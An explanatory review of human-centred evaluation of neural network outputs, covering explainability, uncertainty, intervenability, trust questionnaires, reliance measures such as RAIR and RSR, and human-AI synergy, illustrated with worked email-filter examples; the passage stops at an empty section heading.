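# Human-centred evaluation of explainability, uncertainty and intervenability in neural network outputs

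## What do explainability, uncertainty and intervenability mean to the person using a model?

A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as an email, an X-ray image or a loan application, into an output. When the task is to sort inputs into classes, the output is a set of numbers, one for each class, that add up to one. The class with the largest number becomes the label (say, "fraudulent"), and that number (say, 0.93) is treated as the network's confidence in the label. Developers test the network on cases that were not used in training, and its accuracy is the share of those cases it labels correctly.

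Accuracy measures how often a network is right across many cases, but the person using it has to decide what to do about a single case. They may need to know what the network based its label on (explainability), how reliable that label is (uncertainty), and how to change it if it looks wrong (intervenability).

### Two filters with the same accuracy

Suppose two email filters each label 80 of 100 emails correctly. Filter A gives only labels. Filter B also marks 25 emails as doubtful, and 16 of its 20 mistakes are among those 25. A reader who has time to check 25 emails, and judges each of them correctly, ends up with 96 correct labels using filter B. With filter A, the reader has to choose 25 emails at random, which catches about five of the 20 mistakes and leaves about 85 correct labels.

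Real readers also make mistakes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked people to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, and people working without a model got 76% right. Put a reader of that skill into the example and filter B leads to 90 right answers, while random checking with filter A leads to 79, one fewer than if the reader had left the filter alone. (This assumes that the doubtful emails are no harder for people than the rest, which is generous to filter B.)

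*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives a general rule for when a person should accept a network's label. A right decision earns one point, a wrong one loses β points, and doing the task oneself loses λ points for the effort. A person who gets a share *a* of cases right alone should accept the label whenever the network's confidence is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). For someone who never errs, with effort at half a point and a mistake at one point, the threshold is 0.75. The person ignores labels below the threshold, so the network's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the result. A network that is less accurate on doubtful cases but more accurate on confident ones can therefore raise the payoff. On an artificial dataset built to show this, retraining a simple model for the joint payoff lowered its accuracy from about 86% to 69% and raised the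 average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, the payoff actually obtained went down. All these tests also replaced the person with a formula that always applied the threshold correctly. The results therefore prove that a more accurate model can lead to a lower payoff, but they don't show that this happens often.

Accuracy can also mislead because the person and the model may be looking at the same clue. If a reader has noticed a misspelled sender address and the filter reacts to the same misspelling, the filter's agreement is not new evidence, though it is easy to treat it as such. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analyse this double counting mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their analysis, if a person gives the AI's evidence full weight, overlooks the overlap and already holds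 more than half of that evidence, a more capable AI can make their decisions less accurate.

### Three abilities of the user

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 papers with user studies and found no single definition of explainability, although words such as "user", "understand" and "decision" came up often. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, call the information that a system provides an explanation, and the understanding that a person gains from it an interpretation. For the user, explainability is about interpretation, which means being able to tell what an output is based on and to predict what the model will do with the next case. Prediction belongs in the definition because people can easily feel that they understand a model when they don't, and their predictions can be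 checked. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes that recent human-centred accounts also link understanding to prediction. A reader who knows that the filter reacts to urgent wording can predict that it will flag the landlord's final reminder.

For the person using a model, uncertainty means being able to tell when an output may be wrong. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) collected definitions of model certainty in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* and found that these emphasise telling users when to trust an output. Users can rely on a confidence figure for this only if it matches how often the model is right, a property researchers call calibration.

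Even a well-calibrated confidence estimate covers only the question that the developers set. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish uncertainty, which can be quantified, from what they call incompleteness, where the developers left something out of the problem itself. Their example is a clinical system designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Such a system could give accurate confidence estimates about cholesterol and still give poor advice. Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanations are needed in such cases, because a person who sees what the advice is based on may notice what is missing. They see no need for explanations where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where long use has shown that the system works.

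Intervenability is the ability to change or overrule an output. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, limits the term to changes that apply to one case or for a limited time and leave the system itself unchanged. For example, turning a knob on an office coffee machine to add water to a single cup is an intervention, because the next person still gets the usual coffee. If the knob also changed every later cup, Herrmann would call that reconfiguration.

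The three abilities depend on one another. Herrmann treats reviewing and intervening as inseparable, and adds that people can intervene only if they can tell whether a change is possible and useful, where to make it and what it will do. In one of his examples, a self-parking car is about to roll over the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can take the wheel without knowing anything about the software. But to judge what else the car will get wrong, the driver needs to know whether its sensors can't detect such an area or the system misinterprets their data.

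The email study by Bogani and colleagues used a concept bottleneck model, a neural network that first predicts named features a person can read and then computes its answer from them. The features included time pressure, a request for a reply and a prompt to open an attachment. Some participants saw the model's label for an email together with six boxes, blue for features the model had detected and grey for those it had not, and could switch the boxes. Someone who sees a blue "time pressure" box on an email with no deadline has a reason to doubt the label and can switch the box off. With only a warning of low confidence, the same person could reject the label but would not know what had gone wrong. If the boxes were editable but nothing indicated uncertainty, they would have to inspect every box on every email.

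One reason to correct a feature rather than overrule the label is that the link between the two is often complicated and unknown to the user (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*). A doctor may be certain that an X-ray shows a fracture, but less certain how that should change the model's overall assessment. Correcting the feature lets the doctor contribute what they know and leaves the rest of the computation to the model.

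### Who the user is

Tomsett and colleagues argue that nobody should ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. They distinguish six roles, and a loan application shows most of them. A software company builds the system, a clerk enters the data and reads the output, senior staff set the rules for acting on it, and the applicant lives with the result. Earlier borrowers supplied the training data, and a regulator may come to inspect. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, work with four groups and sort them by what they know and what they are after:

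- **The decision-maker**, such as a doctor or a banker, knows the field well and the technology poorly, and wants support for the case at hand, often quickly.
- **The person decided about**, such as a patient or a loan applicant, usually knows little of either, and wants to understand the decision or contest it.
- **The developer** knows the technology better than the field, and needs explanations that are true to the network's inner workings in order to find and fix faults.
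- **The auditor** knows something of both, and checks fairness and compliance with the rules.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that explanations of single outputs suit the decision-maker and the person the decision is about, while developers and auditors need explanations of how the model behaves in general. Uncertainty and intervenability divide in a similar way. A clerk can use a confidence figure on one application, but an auditor has to know whether such figures are reliable across whole groups of applicants. Herrmann discusses software for detecting social fraud that wrongly flags people with dual citizenship. An official with a veto can correct one case, but if the software flags nearly everyone with dual citizenship, someone has to change the system, which usually takes technical skills.

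These interests can conflict. For example, a lender may not want applicants to understand the system too well, because they might game it. The roles also don't always match job titles. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the doctor or the patient counts as the decision-maker for a treatment.

Decision-makers ultimately need information they can act on. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock screen and asked how they would work with it. Their answers yielded 12 kinds of information and 60 actions, from phoning a pharmacist to feeling better about the output. Because participants only said what they would do, and the screen did not respond, the list is better evidence of what users want from an explanation than of what they would do with one. The study also distinguishes between output, decision and outcome.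 For example, the AI recommends a 30 mg dose (output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (decision), and the patient's pain eases (outcome). Researchers can measure at any of these points, but a good result at one does not guarantee a good result at the next.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of testing an explanation into three kinds, and later work still uses their scheme. In *Interpretability evaluation*, a guidance page from the University of York, Ward illustrates the scheme with software that marks fractures in X-rays.

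*Application-grounded evaluation* tests a system with real users doing the real task. For example, radiologists use the fracture software, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors or make better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include a comparison with explanations written by people, which shows how much a good explanation could help. This kind of evaluation is the most direct test of a system built for a purpose, but also the slowest and most expensive.

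*Human-grounded evaluation* still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual version, they say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different answer. These tests suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure.

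*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses no people. The researcher computes a score that stands in for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), assuming that shorter trees are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once earlier human studies have shown that people can use that type of model. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

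The three kinds of evaluation are supposed to inform one another, with real tasks shaping the simplified ones and human results showing which scores to trust. In practice, human studies are often missing. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could confirm a human study in only 128 (0.7%). The true share is probably higher, because the search picked up human studies only when a paper's title or abstract mentioned human testing. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated with users, which still leaves most of the field without human evidence. Some of the 128 studies did little more than ask people a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

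### A property of the system and its effect on a person

A computed score describes the system. Whether anyone is better off for it is a separate matter, and intervenability shows the gap clearly. Laguna and colleagues define it as a number:

$$\text{intervenability} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat{y}, y) - L(\hat{y}', y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $\hat{y}$ is the model's output before someone edits the features, $\hat{y}'$ is the output afterwards, and $L$ measures the error. The formula gives the average reduction in error from the edits. In the usual test, a script makes the edits by filling in the true feature values. A radiologist at the end of a shift may edit the wrong feature or none at all. Laguna and colleagues note that in a study with people, the participants' edits would replace the script's, and the result could be quite different.

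The other two abilities have the same two sides.

| What the user can do | Property of the system, computed without people | Effect on a person, measured with participants |
|---|---|---|
| Tell what an output rests on and predict the next one | Explanation correctness: how closely the explanation matches what drove the output | How well people predict the model's outputs |
| Know when an output may be wrong | Calibration: how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right | Whether people check the wrong outputs and accept the right ones |
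| Change or overrule an output | Fall in error when a script enters the true feature values | Whether decisions improve when people choose what to change |

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the classic demonstration that people can be better at predicting a model's outputs without being better at using its advice. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone received the same predictions, and only the presentation differed. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People were best at predicting the outputs of the two-feature model with a visible formula, which is as interpretable as a model gets by the field's standards. But they did not follow its advice more closely, even where doing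 so would have helped them. People who could see the formula were also generally worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced an odd apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them, and the difference almost disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out the odd apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that interpretability cannot be set or measured directly. Researchers can vary the design and record what people then do, and the word should refer to that behaviour. An explanation can also satisfy people without being faithful to the model, so Ward wants satisfaction and faithfulness tested separately. Trust (what a user feels about a system), reliance (whether they follow it), understanding and decision quality are related, but one cannot substitute for another, as *Perceived System Predictability*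 stresses for several such outcomes. For example, the reader with filter B might like it more than filter A and predict it better, but still skip the 25 emails it marks.

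## How can trust be defined and measured?

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is how a person then behaves. Research on AI advice often takes this distinction from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still decide that taking the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser but turn down a particular recommendation.

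Lee and See think trust matters most where people can't fully understand a system, because trust then guides how they use it. They discuss how this can go wrong through misuse, where people rely on automation when they shouldn't, and disuse, where people reject its capabilities. These terms are closely related to over-reliance and under-reliance.

Some researchers define trust as a willingness rather than an attitude. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, trust involves a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Wisniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a navigation system. The attitude is the driver's belief that the system will probably get them there on time, the intention is their willingness to follow its route, and reliance is actually following it. The choice of definition affects measurement, because a question about willingness is closer to a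 question about behaviour than a question about belief is.

### When is trust warranted?

People can trust a bad system and distrust a good one. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore separate trust from trustworthiness, which is a model's capability to keep to a "contract", meaning whatever the user expects of it. They want researchers to state this contract. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right about only half of all applicants, no better than chance. If an explanation shows which groups of applicants the model is more reliable for, a loan officer has grounds to trust it for those groups, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

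Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Good models often have polished interfaces, because both take a large budget. But a user who trusts a model because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model never fails.

This definition suggests measuring trust, making the model itself better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust is warranted. Participants also need something at stake, since trust requires risk according to Jacovi and colleagues. They sorted seven datasets from research on explaining language models by how much effort the task takes and how serious a mistake would be, and found only two or three suitable for studying trust. On their account, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust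 nor trustworthiness.

### What do trust questionnaires measure?

Researchers usually measure trust, as an attitude, by asking people about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments selected for measuring appropriate reliance through behaviour, and even among these, nine also included questions about trust.

Schemmer and colleagues measured trust by asking participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale. One was "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support." Another was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", which is a poor fit for software that classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The statements derive from research on salespeople, suppliers and online shops, where a customer's interests are a real concern. Participants' answers to the four statements were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's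 alpha, the usual measure of this, was 0.89 out of a possible 1), but statements that measured something other than trust could be just as consistent.

A better check of a trust scale is whether its scores change when the system's trustworthiness changes. The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which McGrath and colleagues tested the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale on current AI applications and developed a three-item short form. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, as the experiment proposed by Jacovi and colleagues requires. The short form also predicted people's intention to rely on the system. The review recommends the short form for studying whether trust follows the evidence, but warns that a high or low score doesn't by itself establish good judgment.

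Other questionnaires ask people to report their own reliance. One that the review covers, by Hou and colleagues, distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of generative AI. People may not admit to thoughtless use, or may not notice it. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) checked a similar scale against 14 interviews. All 14 participants described several kinds of reliance, depending on the task. Some recalled depending on AI uncritically in the past, but nobody reported doing so now. They may have improved, or may have wanted to make a good impression. The scale may also give similar scores to a student who avoids AI to learn and one who avoids it for fear of punishment.

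### Deciding before and after the advice

Researchers often observe reliance directly by having participants decide twice. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants read 16 hotel reviews. For each one, they judged whether it was genuine, saw the AI's verdict and then judged again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used this design or a variant with more steps.

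The doctor's decision before seeing the AI's advice is needed because the final decision alone doesn't show how the advice affected it. If the doctor and the AI both reach the right diagnosis, the AI may have corrected the doctor or merely agreed. If both are wrong, the advice may have led the doctor away from a correct diagnosis, or the doctor may already have been wrong. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically as well as for measurement.

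But deciding before seeing the AI's advice also changes the task. Someone who has already worked through a case is better prepared to judge the advice, but may also be attached to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect this attachment made their participants follow the AI less. In many workplaces, people also see the advice immediately instead of deciding first. One alternative is to estimate the first decision from the answers of people who worked without AI, but this is also an approximation.

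The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying them.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
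| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
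| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 experiments took the traditional view, which counts every right final answer as appropriate reliance, regardless of the first decision. When there are only two possible answers, appropriate reliance is then the same as the accuracy of person and model together. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) still scores it this way and notes the equivalence, but also reports separately how often people followed or overrode right and wrong advice.

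Another ten experiments used Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view, which covers only the four outcomes where either the user or the model, but not both, was right at first. If the two agree from the start and the user keeps the answer, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the model or on their own judgement. If both are wrong and the user still arrives at the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues count that as collaboration, not reliance.

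These cases do occur. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players agreed on an answer, looked at the guesses of two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. When neither the players nor the AIs were right at first, the teams still found the right answer 5.5% of the time. Agreement could also do harm, as under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI teammate repeated the players' wrong answer. RAIR and RSR, the two measures of the appropriateness view, are cleaner because they leave out agreement, but a study that uses only these measures can't detect this kind of false reassurance.

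The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, covers all eight outcomes and concerns whether the technology's influence on the user did good or harm. Only two of the 22 experiments used it. Its labels can mislead because "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, while elsewhere in the field over-reliance means following wrong advice.

### The four measures

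Take a task with two possible answers, such as sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent. Let $U$ be the number of cases where only the user is right at first, and $M$ the number where only the model is right. The user keeps their own answer in $k$ of the $U$ cases and switches to the model's answer in $s$ of the $M$ cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{s}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{k}{U}$$

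RAIR is the share of their own mistakes that users correct when the model offers the right answer. RSR is the share of right answers that they keep when the model contradicts them. Both run from 0 to 1. For over-reliance and under-reliance, Raees and Papangelis divide the errors by all initial disagreements:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{U-k}{U+M} \qquad\qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{M-s}{U+M}$$

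Other researchers use a different denominator, which can change the result a great deal. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports the proportion of the AI's wrong answers that people used, with no first decision involved.

Suppose users A and B give the same initial answers when classifying 100 emails, and a model classifies the same emails. The users and the model are both right on 58 emails, only the users are right on 12, only the model is right on 22, and neither is right on 8. Each user alone therefore gets 70 right, and the model gets 80. After seeing the model's answers, A always adopts them. B switches to the model's answer on 11 of the 22 emails where only the model is right, and keeps the initial answer on 9 of the 12 where only the users are right. B also keeps the initial answer wherever it matches the model's.

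| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 22/22 = 1 | 11/22 = 0.5 |
| RSR | 0/12 = 0 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Over-reliance, out of all disagreements | 12/34 = 35% | 3/34 = 9% |
| Under-reliance, out of all disagreements | 0/34 = 0% | 11/34 = 32% |
| Wrong advice followed, out of all wrong advice | 20/20 = 100% | 11/20 = 55% |
| Right final answers | 80 | 78 |

User A accepts all the wrong advice, but has an over-reliance score of 35% by one formula and 100% by the other. Over-reliance rates from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both were calculated with the same denominator.

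B can tell good advice from bad to some extent, switching on half of the emails where switching helps and on a quarter of those where it hurts. A doesn't discriminate at all. Yet A ends up with two more right answers. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for a user to do better than the model alone, provided that nothing changes where the two agree at first:

$$\text{RSR}\times U > (1-\text{RAIR})\times M$$

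The left side counts the model's mistakes that the user avoids, and the right side counts the right answers the user refuses. B avoids 9 mistakes but refuses 11 right answers, so B gets two fewer emails right than the model. If B had switched on 14 of the 22 emails instead of 11, B's total would have been 81.

Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as doing better than both the person alone and the model alone, which other researchers call synergy or complementarity. By that definition, neither A nor B relies appropriately. It seems clearer to keep the two ideas separate, since B plainly has an ability that A lacks, whatever their totals. A's approach is also reasonable, because if nobody can spot the model's mistakes case by case, the best policy is to follow whichever is better on average, here the model. But A's results then depend entirely on the model, so if fraudsters change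 their tactics and the model drops to 65 right answers, A does too.

Neither RAIR nor RSR is informative alone, because a user who always switches has a perfect RAIR and one who never switches has a perfect RSR. Someone who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin scores about 0.5 on both and gets about 75 of the 100 emails right. A simple check is to add the two measures. The sum is 1.25 for B, but about 1 for anyone whose decision to switch doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, whether they switch always, never or at random.

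The check casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' findings. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had an average RSR of 0.72, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their average RAIR was only 0.30, meaning that they switched in 30% of the cases where switching would have corrected a mistake, compared with 28% of those where it introduced one. They seem to have been reluctant to switch almost regardless of whether the advice was right. The individual scores must also be noisy, because the AI was right on 8 of the 16 reviews and people were right a little over half the time, which leaves about four reviews to determine each participant's RAIR.

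Reporting both RAIR and RSR also keeps a design from looking like an improvement when it only makes people follow all advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people shown explanations with examples accepted correct advice more often than people shown explanations based on features alone (a higher RAIR), but also accepted wrong advice more often than people shown no explanation (a lower RSR).

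### Does stated trust predict reliance?

Schemmer and colleagues found that their four-item trust score was weakly related to both RAIR and RSR. Participants with higher trust accepted right advice slightly more often (RAIR, standardised coefficient 0.06) and resisted wrong advice slightly less often (RSR, −0.05), on a scale where 0 means no relationship. Trust was related to how much people followed the AI, with no sign that it helped them choose when to follow it.

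Warren and colleagues found a stronger relationship between trust and following AI advice in a fact-checking experiment. They showed 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and, on request, the documents behind the verdict. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Participants' trust scores correlated at .425 with how often they used the verdict. The square of this correlation is about 18%, which is the share of the variation between people in following advice that is associated with trust.

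Sun (2026) reports the same correlation in a doctoral thesis submitted in July, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. It comes from the same experiment, which Sun ran with Warren and colleagues, so the two reports are one finding and not a replication. The thesis, however, describes the questionnaire as measuring "subjective reliance" instead of trust. The new name makes sense because the questionnaire covers intentions as well as beliefs, but it also makes the result less surprising. People who say they are willing to rely on a system tend to rely on it, and these participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so they may simply have been describing what they had just done.

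The overall correlation of .425 also conflicts with the correlations both reports give for the three groups of participants, who saw different kinds of explanation. Those are all negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35). The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how often they followed the advice, so pooling them can't produce a clearly positive correlation. The most likely reason is that one analysis scored the answers in reverse, but neither report mentions this. The .425 figure is provisional until the conflict is resolved.

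Even if a correlation of that size were well established, it would only relate trust to following advice in general. Both User A, who trusts the model completely, and a sceptic who rejects all its advice, right or wrong, would strengthen it. To find out whether trust is associated with good judgment, researchers have to relate it to RAIR and RSR, or at least to how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

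### Why keep the questionnaires?

Behavioural measures of trust require specific advice that a person can accept or reject, and some systems don't offer any. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chatbot with a graphical interface as support for industrial decisions. Participants had no separate recommendations to accept or reject, so they reported how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions.

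RAIR and RSR also require a right answer, which text from generative AI often lacks, as Raees and Papangelis point out. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an AI assistant that argued it was too high, and decided again. Researchers can still compute the switch fraction in this study, which is the share of initial disagreements in which people change their answer to match the AI. In the email example, it would be 100% for user A and 41% for user B. But the switch fraction doesn't distinguish good changes of mind from bad ones, so researchers have to ask participants what they thought of the assistant and why they changed their decisions.

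Even when behavioural measures work, they don't show why people act as they do. A clerk may follow a model because they trust it or because the queue is long, and a developer would want to respond differently in each case. In the fact-checking experiment, people with lower trust reported using the underlying documents more (a correlation of −.29), and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone like that may accept the same verdicts as a trusting colleague after much more work, and a record of final decisions would not show the difference.

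Trust also affects decisions that people make before they see any advice. In one phase of Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, AI teammates could answer on their own, and players could only decide in advance whether to mute them. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team left an AI on, so players' trust partly followed the AIs' real performance. But 73% of the mutings came later than ideal, often after the AI had already lost the team points. The muting records don't show whether those players still trusted the AI or had lost faith in it and were slow to act. A three-item questionnaire between questions could have distinguished these two cases.

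## How can practical usefulness be measured apart from the model's accuracy?

An aid, such as a model's label, an explanation or a confidence figure, is useful to the extent that a person decides better with it than they would have without it. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to this difference.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, show how far the two can diverge. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models from 2024. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%. By the researchers' estimate, GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, with overlapping margins of error. So a gap of 32 points in accuracy shrank to about 8 points in usefulness, and a model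 that was worse than the average person still helped. (People always worked with the AI second, but a further analysis that separated out practice and fatigue gave much the same result.)

According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), benchmark tests track a model's stand-alone value, but its worth as an assistant depends on its joint value with what the person already knows. People may not realise all of this joint value, because they may misread the model's advice or give it the wrong weight.

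### Team performance and synergy

The simplest measure compares how well the person performs with the model and alone. User B from the email example gets 70 of 100 emails right alone and 78 with the model, a gain of eight. But the model alone gets 80 right, so a company that could let it sort the emails unaided would get better results without B. A person and a model have synergy when they perform better together than either does alone.

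Which comparison matters depends on the alternative. If the law requires a human decision, the relevant result is the eight emails. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion about a whole field. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis, finds that people with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove two requirements for synergy when people keep any answer the model agrees with. To beat the model, people must meet Schemmer and colleagues' condition, which B narrowly fails. To beat their own unaided score, they must be right more often than wrong when they switch to the model's answer, which B easily does, with 11 good switches and 3 bad ones.

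Campagner and colleagues then looked at seven medical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and decided again. Synergy appeared in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can weaken people's efforts to correct it. But in these four datasets, clinicians seem to have corrected the AI too much. In the study of knee scans, radiologists rejected correct advice in 238 of 284 cases and accepted wrong advice in only 21 of 223. In the other three studies without synergy, clinicians also rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it.

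Synergy, where a team outperforms both the person and the AI alone, doesn't prove that people use advice well. In a study of ulcerative colitis, clinicians rejected correct advice in 345 of 519 cases, yet with the AI they were right 84% of the time, compared with 83% for clinicians alone and 80% for the AI alone. The clinicians were already accurate on their own, and they rejected most of the AI's mistakes.

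*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) lists other limitations of synergy as a measure. Synergy is relative, so an unskilled person and a bad model can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone. An average gain can hide a loss for one group of patients or applicants. Nobody can achieve synergy with a perfect model, even though deferring to that model would be sensible. Researchers can also establish synergy only once they know the right answers, so it can't help a doctor decide how to treat a current patient.

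A result may not carry over to new questions. Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged the sentiment of reviews and solved logic problems with fixed advice. When they treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the synergy held for sentiment but not for logic.

### Payoff, time, effort and confidence

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally serious. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) gives an example in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. If the chance of a delay is 40%, booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking earns 2 cents. Not booking is therefore the right decision, but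 a researcher who scored accuracy would mark it wrong whenever the flight left on time, which is 60% of the time. Scoring decisions by payoff fixes this, but only if someone can specify how serious each mistake is.

Usefulness also depends on how much time and effort a task takes. An aid that halves the work without changing accuracy is useful, but team performance and synergy don't measure this benefit. Time alone is no better as a measure, because people also save time when they stop checking, as with User A, who adopts every label and needs almost no time.

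Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost of working together from the gain:

$$\text{net gain} = \Delta - \lambda c$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reduction in error compared with the better of person and model alone, $c$ is the cost (minutes of staff time, for instance), and $\lambda$ is the improvement that an institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose B improves a little and gets 81 emails right, one more than the model, which counts as synergy. If B spends 50 minutes reading, and the company thinks one extra right label is worth 20 minutes, the net gain is 1 − 50/20 = −1.5 emails. Ferrario and colleagues give the similar example of a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of a reliable tool. She and the tool together do slightly better than either alone, but she must document every extra round of checking for the court, and cases pile up. The formula's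 weakness is that institutions can reasonably choose different values of $\lambda$, so a net gain means little unless the researcher reports the value used.

A person's confidence in their own decision affects what they do next. Two doctors may both be right in 80% of cases, but if one of them has doubts about the other 20%, that doctor can ask a colleague. A useful measure is therefore whether people are more confident in their right decisions than in their wrong ones, since an aid that makes them surer of every decision has not helped.

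Campagner and colleagues recommend a measure from psychology for this, the area under the Type 2 ROC curve. It is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right decisions from wrong ones, and 1 means that the person was always more confident in the right ones. The measure doesn't show how many decisions were right or whether people acted on their doubts. Campagner and colleagues also warn that the ability to correct an AI can't be reduced to this measure.

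### How much better could the person have done?

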